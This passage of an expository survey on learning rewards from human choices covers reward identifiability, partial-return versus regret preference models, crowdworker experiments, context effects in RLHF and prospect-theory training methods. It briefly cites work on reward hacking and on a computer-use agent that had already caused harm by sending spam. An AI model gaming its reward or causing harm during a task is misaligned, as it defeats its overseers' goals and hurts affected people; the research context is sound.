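Noise in people's answers solves the problem in theory, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the differences in reward are. But under the logit rule, people would prefer the safe result to a win once in about 60,000 answers if a win is worth 11, and once in about 8,000 if it is worth 9. No realistic dataset would be large enough to measure the frequency of such rare mistakes, and any that did appear would more likely be misclicks than signs of how much a win is worth.

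This failure can occur even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −3, or in two steps that each have the same smaller penalty. The two-step route is better if each penalty is 1, for a total of −2, but worse if each is 2, for a total of −4. In both cases, people who compare single steps prefer the smaller penalty to −3, so their answers do not show which route is better.

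**A constant added to every reward** cannot be recovered under the partial-return model from answers about segments of equal length, with or without noise, just as with learned advantages. This is harmless if every attempt at the task takes the same number of steps, but in Ana's grid a large enough constant makes it best never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically in such grids unless they corrected for the problem. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers often give every task a fixed length. Regret does not have this weakness, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes which segments have the least regret.

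**The discount factor with one-step segments.** The partial return of a single step is its immediate reward, whatever the discount factor. Suppose a chatbot's clarifying question has a reward 2 lower than a direct answer but raises the next turn's reward by 3. Asking is better if the discount factor is above 0.67 and worse if it is below. If raters judge by partial return, comparisons of single responses cannot show whether asking is better. This problem does not arise if they judge by regret.

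### Watching people in a second environment

Shaping depends on where actions lead, so observing the same person under different transitions can rule it out. Let R be the cost of replacing Ana's engine and c the monthly cost of an old one, both relative to a month with a new engine. With the original engine, her 27% replacement rate is consistent with every pair of costs that satisfies

R = 1.9c + 0.72

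If the analyst also sees her replace the better engine 36% of the time, the costs must satisfy

R = 2.64c − 0.17

Only c = 1.2 and R = 3 satisfy both equations.

Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments generally determines the reward up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Behaviour from two people with the same rewards but different discount factors can also do this if the analyst knows both factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the reward in this way, which an analyst can check before collecting data. Rawat and Rust add that the reward does not always need to be fully identified, because a result from the same year shows that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good behaviour in a new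 one even when part of the reward remains unknown.

In practice, the environments must differ a lot. Suppose the analyst misjudges Ana's second replacement rate by one percentage point. If the engine has a 50% chance of staying new, the estimate of c changes by about 0.1. If the chance is only 2%, the two equations are almost the same, and the estimate changes by nearly 4. Cao and colleagues warn that this sensitivity often matters most, because analysts always estimate choice frequencies and transitions with some error.

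An experimenter can choose the environments for this purpose. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a maze whose layout the experimenter can change. If there are no limits on the layouts, a small number of them reveals everything such experiments can reveal. If there are limits, choosing each new layout for the information it adds works nearly as well as choosing the best possible set. But the method assumes that the person wants the same thing in every maze, which may be false if a new environment changes their tastes.

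A deadline can replace the second environment. Suppose Ana will scrap the van on a known date, after which nothing about it matters to her. In the last month she keeps an old engine 86% of the time. Because she has no future months to consider, this implies that R − c = 1.8. One month earlier she keeps it 70% of the time. The drop shows how much she dislikes entering the last month with an old engine, which lets the analyst work out that c = 1.2. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this method. The rewards must not change as the deadline approaches, the analyst must know what the final state is worth, and the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

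### Finding out how far ahead people look

The deadline calculation used Ana's discount factor, which an analyst would not normally know. Abbring and Daljord explain that without further restrictions, any discount factor from 0 up to 1 can fit the same choices perfectly if paired with a suitable reward function. Researchers therefore often pick a plausible value such as 0.95.

An alternative is to compare behaviour in two situations with the same immediate payoff but different prospects. Someone who ignores the future behaves the same in both, so any difference is evidence of looking ahead. Abbring and Daljord discuss several examples from earlier research. Members of a petrol station's reward scheme buy more often as they get closer to a reward, although the petrol is no more useful to them. American patients on one Medicare drug plan paid 25% of their costs until their total spending for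 the year reached $2,510, and then all of their costs up to $5,726. Patients who look ahead would start to cut back before reaching $2,510.

Suppose that engines in another van cost the same to run at one and two months old but much more at three months. A replacement costs the same at any age. The owner replaces 10% of one-month-old engines, 20% of two-month-old ones and 50% of three-month-old ones. The difference in the log-odds of keeping the two younger engines is

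log(90/10) − log(80/20) = 0.81

Since their running costs are equal, this difference comes entirely from the future. Being able to choose next month whether to replace an engine is worth −log P(replace) more than having to replace it. This is 1.61 if the engine will be two months old and 0.69 if it will be three months old, a difference of 0.92. The discount factor is therefore 0.81/0.92, or about 0.88. If the owner replaced both of the younger engines equally often, the discount factor would be 0.

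This calculation gives a single answer because replacing the engine resets its age, so the future after a replacement is always the same. Abbring and Daljord prove that, in general, one such restriction narrows the discount factor to a list of separate values, which is finite if we exclude values very close to 1. In one of their examples, both 0.34 and 0.95 fit the data exactly. A person who cares little about large differences in the future can behave just like one who cares a lot about small differences. A second restriction may rule out one of the two values.

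These restrictions also make the model testable, because there may be no discount factor that satisfies them. But they depend on the assumption that the immediate payoffs are equal. Abbring and Daljord consider it questionable for Zurcher's buses, where it would require two mileages with the same operating cost. They also report an earlier result that without assumptions about the distribution of the noise, every discount factor becomes possible again.

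A model of present-biased people, who give extra weight to the current moment, needs two discount parameters instead of one. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that at least two restrictions are necessary to identify these parameters.

### Predictions that do not need the exact reward

The analyst can sometimes make predictions about new circumstances without knowing which of the possible reward functions is correct. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, provide a framework for determining which of these predictions are identified even though the model is not.

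If the government pays Ana a subsidy of 1 for each replacement of the original engine, her replacement rate rises from 27% to 44% with the true costs. The other three reward functions in the table also give 44%, because the subsidy adds the same known amount to each of them and shaping still has no effect on choices. If a sale halves the price of a replacement instead, the predicted rate is 53% with the true costs, 38% with the logarithm of the choice probabilities, and 27% if the analyst has assumed that replacements cost nothing.

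Van der Laan and colleagues show that predictions are also unambiguous when an option is removed. If the analyst knows how people choose from the full menu, every reward function that fits those choices gives the same prediction for the shorter menu, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. The algorithm of Li and colleagues does not meet this condition, because it infers rewards using a person's own discount factor but then plans without discounting. The policy it chooses can therefore depend on the assumption that one action has a total value of zero, even though that assumption does not affect how well the model fits the data.

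According to *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026), the data do not identify a prediction if it changes when the analyst sets the arbitrary payoff to a different value. The forecasts for the better engine fail this check, since they range from 20% to 36%. The comparison between never replacing the original engine and always replacing it passes, with a gap of 3.8 under all four reward functions. A prediction that passes may still be uncertain for other reasons.

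When a prediction fails the check, partial knowledge can still narrow its range. If the analyst knows only that a replacement costs between 2 and 4, Ana's replacement rate with the better engine will be between 31% and 42%, which is enough to conclude that the rate will rise. *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026) starts instead with the prediction the analyst needs. It addresses which quantities to fix in advance and which to estimate, so that small errors in the fixed ones affect that prediction as little as possible.

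## Which choice model fits real people, and whether people can be taught one

Proofs about what can be learned from data assume that people follow a particular choice model. Only experiments can show whether they do, and such experiments are scarce. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based methods published between 2012 and 2024. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of these methods on anyone but themselves.

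### The delivery task

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each $5. The subjects judged clips of a delivery van in a task with no randomness, set on a map of ten by ten cells. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either event ends the task. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. Some cells contain a roadblock, which costs another $1, or a coin worth $1, which stays in place after the van passes.

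An inferred goal can be checked only against a known one, so Knox and colleagues told subjects to maximise the van's profit. Subjects drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, and twice on the map used in the study. Next they compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long, and took a quiz on the rules. The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on the quiz and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

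The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree. Suppose that in the first clip the van drives three cells away from the destination and picks up a coin on each, while in the second it drives three cells towards the destination along an empty road. The coins cancel the cost of the moves, so the first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second has −3. But the van in the first clip has to come back, and the detour leaves it $1 worse off overall, so the first clip has a regret of 1 and the second has 0. With a noise scale of 1, the partial-return model predicts that 95% of people choose the first clip, and the regret model predicts that 73% choose the second.

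### How well each model predicted the answers

Knox and colleagues measured fit by cross-entropy loss on answers they had not used to set the noise scale. The right-hand column below converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave to the answer people chose.

| Choice model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds for every pair | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
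| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them well, partly because subjects could answer "same". Such an answer adds at least 0.693 to the loss whatever the model predicts. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, brought no improvement.

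A separate test supports the view that people consider more than the rewards in a clip. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the one in which the van's prospects had improved more. The rank correlations were about 0.3 or higher, with p below 0.0001.

In the last row of the table, with the weight on partial return set to 1, the fitted weight on the value of the last state is 0.94 and the weight on the value of the first state is −0.53. Under regret, these two weights would be 1 and −1. Under Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return, they would be 1 and 0 if people value states accurately. The fitted weights are therefore about halfway between the two theories.

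When two clips both show perfect driving but one starts from a cell worth $4 more, regret predicts an even split. At the noise level in these data, bootstrapped return predicts that 79% of people prefer the clip with the better start, and the fitted weights predict about 65%. People gave some credit for a good position, but less than if they had ignored where the van started. Knox and colleagues tried a model that leaves out the starting value, but they compared it with regret only by the policies it produced, and regret did at least as well throughout.

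### The policies that followed

To test the learned rewards, the researchers computed the best policy for each fitted reward function and scored that policy by the true rewards, with 0 for random driving and 1 for the best possible driving. They counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The results were similar when the learned rewards were tested on 100 new maps, although the two models did equally well at several dataset sizes.

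These results favor partial return, because Knox and colleagues had added a second round of data to help it. That round included clips in which the task ends early, which help determine the constant that partial return otherwise leaves open. Without those clips, the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model scored 0.999. Most of the difference in policy quality therefore came from what could be learned from the answers rather than from how well each model predicted them.

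The task was also easy for the regret model, because the grid was small enough for the researchers to compute the value of every cell. The study does not show that regret would keep its advantage when an algorithm has to estimate those values with a neural network.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) nevertheless cites the finding as a reason not to simulate human answers by partial return on short segments. It compares whole trajectories instead, although this makes it harder to tell which step deserves credit.

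### Changing the answers instead of the model

If people do not follow the model that an algorithm assumes, a developer can change the model or try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, tests the second option in five experiments, four of them with the delivery van. The researchers again taught subjects the rewards first.

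The table shows how often people's answers agreed with a rule applied without noise, for a control group and for a group the researchers had steered towards that rule. The last column shows whether, when the algorithm assumed the same rule, the steered group's answers led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's.

| Intervention | Rule | Control group | Steered group | Better policies? |
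|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | No |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Yes |
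| Rewording, in a task with chance events | Regret without the correction for luck | 67.8% | 69.4% | Yes |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In all four experiments without chance events, regret described the control group's choices better than partial return did. This is a useful replication, especially since the controls in the training and rewording experiments had seen only a running score, the partial return, during practice.

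**Displaying the score.** Thirty-nine people saw each clip's partial return beside it, 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the figures, but their answers shifted strongly towards the choice model based on the figure they saw. But the groups did not judge the same mix of clips. A later round, with more subjects and different kinds of pairs, supplied over 40% of the comparisons in each group that saw a figure but only 21% in the control group, so the display may not explain all of the difference in answers. The method is also impractical, because anyone who can calculate these figures already knows the reward function.

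*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that people sometimes overrode such a figure. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's total reward displayed above it to guide them when they were unsure. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other robot's movements looked clumsy or indirect. Subjects in the delivery task had no such reason to disagree with the number, since the experimenters had told them that only profit mattered.

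Ten people per group learned to calculate either the "score so far", which is the partial return, or the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the most the van could still earn. They practised on 18 pairs of paths, with feedback on the last 12. The instructions also covered mistakes to avoid. For example, the researchers told the partial-return group not to choose a path because the van might do better later. Each person then made 50 comparisons without feedback. The researchers asked them directly which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned.

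Each group's answers moved towards the rule it had learned, but only the regret group's answers led to better policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure of partial return to the undetermined constant, since the clips consisted of random moves and were not chosen to fix it. When they added 50 computer-labelled pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, partial return led to good policies more often. Answers can therefore follow the assumed model and still give too little information about the goal.

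A developer who wants to learn an unknown goal has to train raters on a different task. New groups of ten learned a rule on the van task and then judged clips of a spaceship with different rewards. The partial-return group applied its rule to the spaceship clips, but the regret group's answers fit the regret rule no better than the control group's did.

Fatigue may explain this. On seven-point scales, the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating (2.4 against 1.2) and less skill at working out its score (4.6 against 6.0). There was also less room for improvement, because the controls already agreed with regret in 73% of their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead of arithmetic. Oddly, the regret group's answers still led to better policies. The researchers compared curves without a significance test, so the improvement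 may be due to chance.

**Rewording the question.** The cheapest intervention changes only a sentence. Nine people per group answered one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

Asking about immediate outcomes shifted answers modestly but significantly towards partial return. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference, though both sets of answers led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's.

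### Judging decisions or results

The final experiment added tunnels that carry the van to another tunnel at random. This means a good decision can turn out badly, so regret makes different predictions with and without the correction for luck. One group of ten answered the question about decision-making. Another answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up.

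Neither question moved answers significantly towards its intended rule. The question about where to start moved them significantly towards the other rule, the form of regret that evaluates decisions. With so many tests, this result may be due to chance, but it shows that designers cannot infer a question's effect from its wording alone.

In the control group, where nobody steered people's answers, the rule based on results agreed with 67.8% of answers and the rule based on decisions agreed with 65.9%. With ten people, this difference is too small to show whether people judge a choice, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win, by the decision or by the result.

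These experiments also can't show whether regret or bootstrapped return better describes people's choices. In every experiment except the one that displayed scores, both clips in a pair started from the same cell, so bootstrapped return and regret without the correction for luck predict the same answers unless people misjudge the value of a state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave bootstrapped return to future work. Separating the theories would require clips with different starting points, or subjects with false beliefs about the map. Assmus and colleagues propose that people forecast how the policy on the screen will continue. Testing that would require yet another design, because clips of random moves show no policy worth forecasting.

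### What small grids can show

A map of a hundred cells encourages people to look ahead. The subjects could also see the destination in every clip, had driven there themselves, and knew they were to judge profit over the whole journey. A crowdworker who watches two seconds of a robot's movement has none of these aids. The studies are good evidence that people can take the future into account when they compare short clips, but people probably do so less in other settings.

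The samples are also small and selective. Knox and colleagues kept only 35% of their subjects. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded nine of 19 people from the control group, nine of 19 from the partial-return group and one of 11 from the regret group. The regret group may have lost fewer people because learning about regret helped them understand the task, or because the groups differed from the outset. The significance tests treat answers as independent, although each person gave about 50 of them, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than samples of nine or ten people warrant.

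The most important limitation is that the experimenters supplied the goal. *CRED* (2026) uses the same design for robots. Participants compared a robot's possible paths after being told, for instance, that the robot should avoid passing over electronics. The instruction gives the researchers a true reward function to measure their results against, but a developer who could write such an instruction would have little need for feedback.

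Experiments that don't set people's goals have the opposite problem. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight participants rated the behaviour of simulated robots and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar total rewards. Without knowing the participants' goals, we can't tell whether they cared about something that the programmed reward omitted or judged the attempts by a different rule.

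### Longer tasks and conversations

Recent human data on longer tasks do little to show which choice model fits people best. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people with programming skills each judged ten situations in which an agent had already caused harm, such as sending a spam email, and had to respond. Because the response didn't cause the bad starting position, this setting would suit a test of whether raters subtract the starting value, but the study was designed to find out which responses people prefer.

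The cost of human evaluation is a large obstacle for agents that operate computers, since a run may take hundreds of steps, each dependent on the earlier ones. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), this cost has led many researchers to use language models as judges instead. Its own judges decide, for every step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was still feasible and whether the agent made progress. These questions are close to asking for the change in state value at each step, and the answers give much more detail than a single preference between two runs.

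The same question about parts and wholes arises with conversations. Crowdworkers for *InterMT* (2025) rated single turns on four criteria, then the whole conversation on five, and based their preferences on the combined scores. This procedure makes them consider the whole conversation, but it also prescribes much of how they judge it, so their preferences are poor evidence of what they would have done unprompted.

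The shopping study by Liang and colleagues comes closer to a test, because people rated the same conversation twice. With the assistant trained on immediate feedback, average satisfaction fell by more than a point, to 2.65 out of 5, once buyers learned whether the product met their needs. It barely changed with the assistant trained on hindsight. Bootstrapped return would predict this drop if the first rating included an optimistic forecast. But the drop would also occur if people first rated only the conversation and then took the purchase into account. Telling these explanations apart would have required asking buyers what they expected before revealing the outcome.

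### Measuring goals or replacing them

Training people to answer in the way that an algorithm assumes can look like better measurement or like rigging the data.

The argument for teaching people a choice model is that the wording of any question affects the answers, so a developer might as well choose wording whose effect is known. Christiano and colleagues, for example, told their raters to consider only what happened in the clip. If a coding agent guesses at a fix without running any tests, the guess happens to work, and a rater says she dislikes the run, the developer cannot tell whether she objects to the code or to the guessing. Her answer is easier to interpret if the developer asks which agent made better decisions.

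On this view, training changes only how she expresses her goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer some evidence for this. The answers of people trained in partial return fitted the regret model worse than the controls' answers did. If training had merely taught people more about the rewards, their answers should have fitted both models better. The researchers also suggest collecting judgements of both results and decisions, since an algorithm can learn more from the two together. With a lottery, for example, judgements of results show that winning is better than losing, and judgements of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

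The argument against training raters to follow a choice model is that these experiments could not have detected a change in people's goals, because the experimenters set the goal. Outside the laboratory, a rater's objection to a rule may be information that the developer needs. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2, while people trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3. Many of those trained in partial return must have chosen clips that they did not think were better. If the volunteers who disliked clumsy robots had been trained to follow the displayed total, their dislike would not have appeared in the data. The problem would be worse if a developer displayed scores from a partly trained reward model, since raters who deferred to those scores would confirm the model's mistakes.

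Part of the disagreement is about what a preference is. If people have a settled reward function and differ only in how they turn it into answers, teaching them a common rule standardizes their answers without changing what they want. But the rule would shape what they want if they work that out while comparing the options, as some of the behavioural economists cited by Lambert and colleagues would suggest. People already change their answers when they know that a machine will learn from them, which makes it harder to say how they would answer without any outside influence.

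Shaping is easiest to justify when the instruction specifies which question people should answer, such as whether to judge the decision or its result, but lets them decide what counts as good. It is much harder to justify when the instruction also specifies how to score. To check for harm, a developer can ask raters how often they disagreed with the rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. The developer can also have people who never learned the rule use the trained machine and then judge its behaviour. If they are less satisfied than people who used a machine trained on unshaped answers, shaping improved the fit to the model but made the machine worse at learning what people want.

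## Mistakes, context effects and changing preferences

Teaching raters a rule can bring their answers closer to an algorithm's choice model, but it does not change most of their ordinary habits of choice. The models described so far mostly assume a person has one stable utility function and treat departures from it as random, but psychologists have documented many systematic departures. People's choices depend on the other options available, what they are used to, how soon a reward arrives and the wording of the question.

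### Options that are nearly the same

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The logit rule then implies that the car and the bus have equal utility. The bus company now paints half of its buses blue and changes nothing else. A blue bus has the same utility as a red one, so the rule predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, which means only a third will drive. With nine colours of bus, it predicts that 10% will drive. In reality, half would still drive, and the bus passengers would split between the colours.

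The prediction goes wrong because the logit rule fixes the ratio of any two choice probabilities:

P(car) / P(red bus) = exp(v(car) − v(red bus))

The right-hand side does not depend on the blue bus. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It follows from the assumption that the random terms are independent. That assumption is false here because a commuter's private reason to avoid the red bus, such as a dislike of crowds, also applies to the blue one.

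This problem affects all text, because any response has close paraphrases. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) consider a population in which 60% of people want one kind of response and 40% want another. When raters choose among two responses of the first kind and one of the second, the majority splits evenly between its two, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model that fits these shares scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, and a chatbot trained on it produces what the minority wants.

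They also work out when this happens. Suppose the chatbot produces the majority's kind of response with probability q, and raters choose from k of its responses at a time. With unlimited data, the learned reward favours the minority's kind if the majority's share of the population is below

(q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k)

With pairs, this threshold is 50% whatever q is, so the majority always wins. With four responses and q = 80%, the threshold is 66%, so a 60% majority loses. At q = 95%, it rises to 73%. A chatbot that already produces mostly popular responses is therefore more likely to learn the minority's preference.

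Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with a real reward model and the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-4 simulated the raters and chose an informative answer over a concise one about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model's preferences matched about 70% of the test choices. After training on sets of one concise and three informative answers, they matched fewer than half. In those sets, the three informative answers split the 70% between them, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the concise one.

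Some methods can go wrong even when raters compare responses in pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the chatbot's probabilities as scores. If 60% of raters prefer one idea to another, it makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. With 10 wordings of the first idea and 100 of the second, the chatbot expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to bias chatbots towards long responses, because there are more ways to word them.

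Near-duplicates also matter when people demonstrate a task. Suppose Ana can walk to work along the street or by one of nine almost identical routes across the park, and she takes the street half the time. An algorithm that applies the logit rule to whole routes infers that the street's reward is 2.2 higher than the park's, when she is indifferent between them. Dynamic discrete choice has a similar flaw. Duplicating every action in a state raises the state's value by log 2, or 0.69, so the model can wrongly predict that someone would take a detour to reach a stop with two identical buses instead of one.

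One way economists fix this is the nested logit model, which lets similar options share part of their random term. Another approach drops utilities and assigns probabilities to complete rankings. For example, half the commuters might rank the car first, a quarter the red bus first and the blue bus second, and a quarter the blue bus first and the red bus second. If the blue bus disappears, its passengers move to the red one. *Random Preference Model* (Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to options described by several attributes, and on real data its model consistently predicted choices better than the standard logit.

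Some context effects are harder to capture. In an attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A makes A look better. If this raises A's share of choices from 50% to 60%, no random utility model with stable utilities can fit the data, because in such a model a new option cannot raise another option's share. Ghaderi and colleagues argue that such increases are rare, and that their model fits milder effects, in which A loses less than its rivals. Pairwise comparisons show only two options at a time, though raters may still have the previous question in mind.

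### Gains, losses and chances

In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the 1992 version, an outcome z has the subjective value

(z − z₀)^α if it is at or above the reference point z₀
−λ · (z₀ − z)^α if it is below

The median subject in their experiments with monetary gambles had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Gaining $100 is then worth 58 and losing $100 is worth −129. If we ignore probability distortion, a person with these values accepts a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could also win at least $251.

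Suppose Ana turns down a coin flip that would win $150 or lose $100. An analyst can fit this refusal with an ordinary utility function that falls steeply below her present wealth. But a machine that manages her savings may face a hundred such flips, and accepting them all would lose money less than 2% of the time. The machine should accept them if her aversion to each loss is a mistake, but it may be right to refuse if the distress of each loss is part of what she wants to avoid. It cannot tell which is true from her refusal alone, because the refusal is consistent with both.

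Reference points also make learning from feedback harder. A robot that cleans the kitchen in twelve minutes disappoints someone used to ten and pleasantly surprises someone used to fifteen. A reward function that depends only on the robot's behaviour cannot represent both reactions.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a training method for chatbots on prospect theory. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) needs only a judgement of each response as good or bad. As in DPO, the reward r compares how likely the chatbot and the reference model are to produce the response, here as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The reference point z is the average of r over the chatbot's own responses. Training maximises the average of

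λ_D · σ(β(r − z)) for good responses
λ_U · σ(β(z − r)) for bad responses

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). This S-shaped curve replaces the original power function, which made training unstable.

KTO matched or outperformed DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though the researchers split each comparison into one good and one bad response. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still outperformed DPO after they threw away up to 90% of the good responses. The table shows the accuracy of another model after different kinds of training.

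| Training method | Maths word problems | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, good and bad responses weighted equally | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, bad responses weighted twice as heavily | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO, good responses weighted twice as heavily | 43.0% | 45.3% |
| KTO with a straight line instead of the S-shaped curve | 42.0% | 6.1% |

These results are weak evidence that raters are loss-averse. KTO weights good and bad responses equally by default, and the version closest to the human median loss aversion of 2.25 did worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good responses slightly more total weight in most tasks. The "gain" in KTO is also a change in the chatbot's probabilities, which the rater never experiences.

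A more mundane explanation is that the S-shaped curve is robust to bad data. It is nearly flat far from the reference point, so a response that the chatbot rates very differently from the rater has little effect on training. At β(r − z) = −5, a response marked good has about a fortieth of the effect that it would have at the reference point. DPO's cross-entropy loss instead gives the most surprising answers the greatest effect. Giving surprising answers little weight helps if they are mistakes but not if they contain the most important information. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

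In prospect theory, people also overweight unlikely extreme outcomes. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) add this distortion to DPO, KTO and a reinforcement-learning method. Training on the chatbot's fresh responses normally gives win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset, and adding the distortion closed this gap on instruction-following. But they assume that the distortion has the same shape for text as for money, so the improvement does not show that raters perceive probabilities this way.

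### Plans that people abandon

Economists often explain preference reversals like Ana's choice between $100 and $110 with hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of d multiplies a reward by 1/(1 + kd). The multiplier falls quickly at first and then slowly, so a reward gains extra appeal as it gets close. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the example of someone who buys a gym membership to exercise and later prefers to go home.

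*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers goals from such behaviour. To put numbers on its main example, suppose donuts give Ana 4 units of pleasure at once and 2 units of regret one step later. A vegetarian café gives her 1 unit of pleasure at once and 3 units one step later. The café is one step beyond the donut shop, and k = 1.

| | Five steps before the donut shop | At its door |
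|---|---|---|
| Donuts | 4/6 − 2/7 = 0.38 | 4 − 2/2 = 3.0 |
| Café | 1/7 + 3/8 = 0.52 | 1/2 + 3/3 = 1.5 |

Ana sets out for the café but ends up with donuts. She is naive, meaning she plans as if her later self will share her present priorities. Ben has the same tastes but is sophisticated, meaning he predicts the temptation. He takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop.

The algorithm considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise and planning type. It computes the probability of the observed path under each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to find which are most plausible. Ana's detour implies that she values the café more than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could have walked past the shop.

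In one test, a person chose donuts twice and the third time took the long route to the café. The algorithm assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the third trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same paths, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

Those majorities are narrow, and the comparison tests whether the algorithm reasons about others as people do. People may be wrong about what the traveller really wanted. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. Their algorithm also treats undiscounted utility as the true goal. That is a reasonable view of dieting, but the data do not establish it, and someone could equally say that Ana's real preference is the one she has at the shop door.

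### Why behaviour fits any goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that this ambiguity is general. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly that behaviour.

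Suppose that Ana buys a donut whenever she passes the shop.

| What Ana wants | How she plans | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Donuts | She picks the best option | Bring her donuts |
| A healthy lunch | She gives in to temptation | Steer her away from the shop |
| Never to eat a donut | She always picks the worst option | Keep donuts away from her |
| Nothing in particular | She acts from habit | Anything |

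All four descriptions predict Ana's purchases perfectly. Watching her in a second environment can rule out potential-based shaping, but it can't distinguish these descriptions, because a planner that always picks the worst option can do so in every environment. Without further assumptions, the possible harm is large. For any policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

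Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They argue that this criterion fails:

1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits Ana's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function gives her behaviour, so a slightly longer program can output the behaviour itself.
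2. A few more lines turn the behaviour into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for everything else. Combine it with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
3. This pair fits perfectly and is almost as short as the shortest one. It says that Ana never makes a mistake.

A similar trick reverses the true goal by negating the reward function and having the planner minimize reward instead of maximizing it. This hardly lengthens the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

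They also argue that the true pair is probably more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part is a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on the programming language being reasonable, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

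### What assumptions and extra data can settle

The result does not rule out that weak assumptions could be enough, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal ones will be, given enough data. They point out that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

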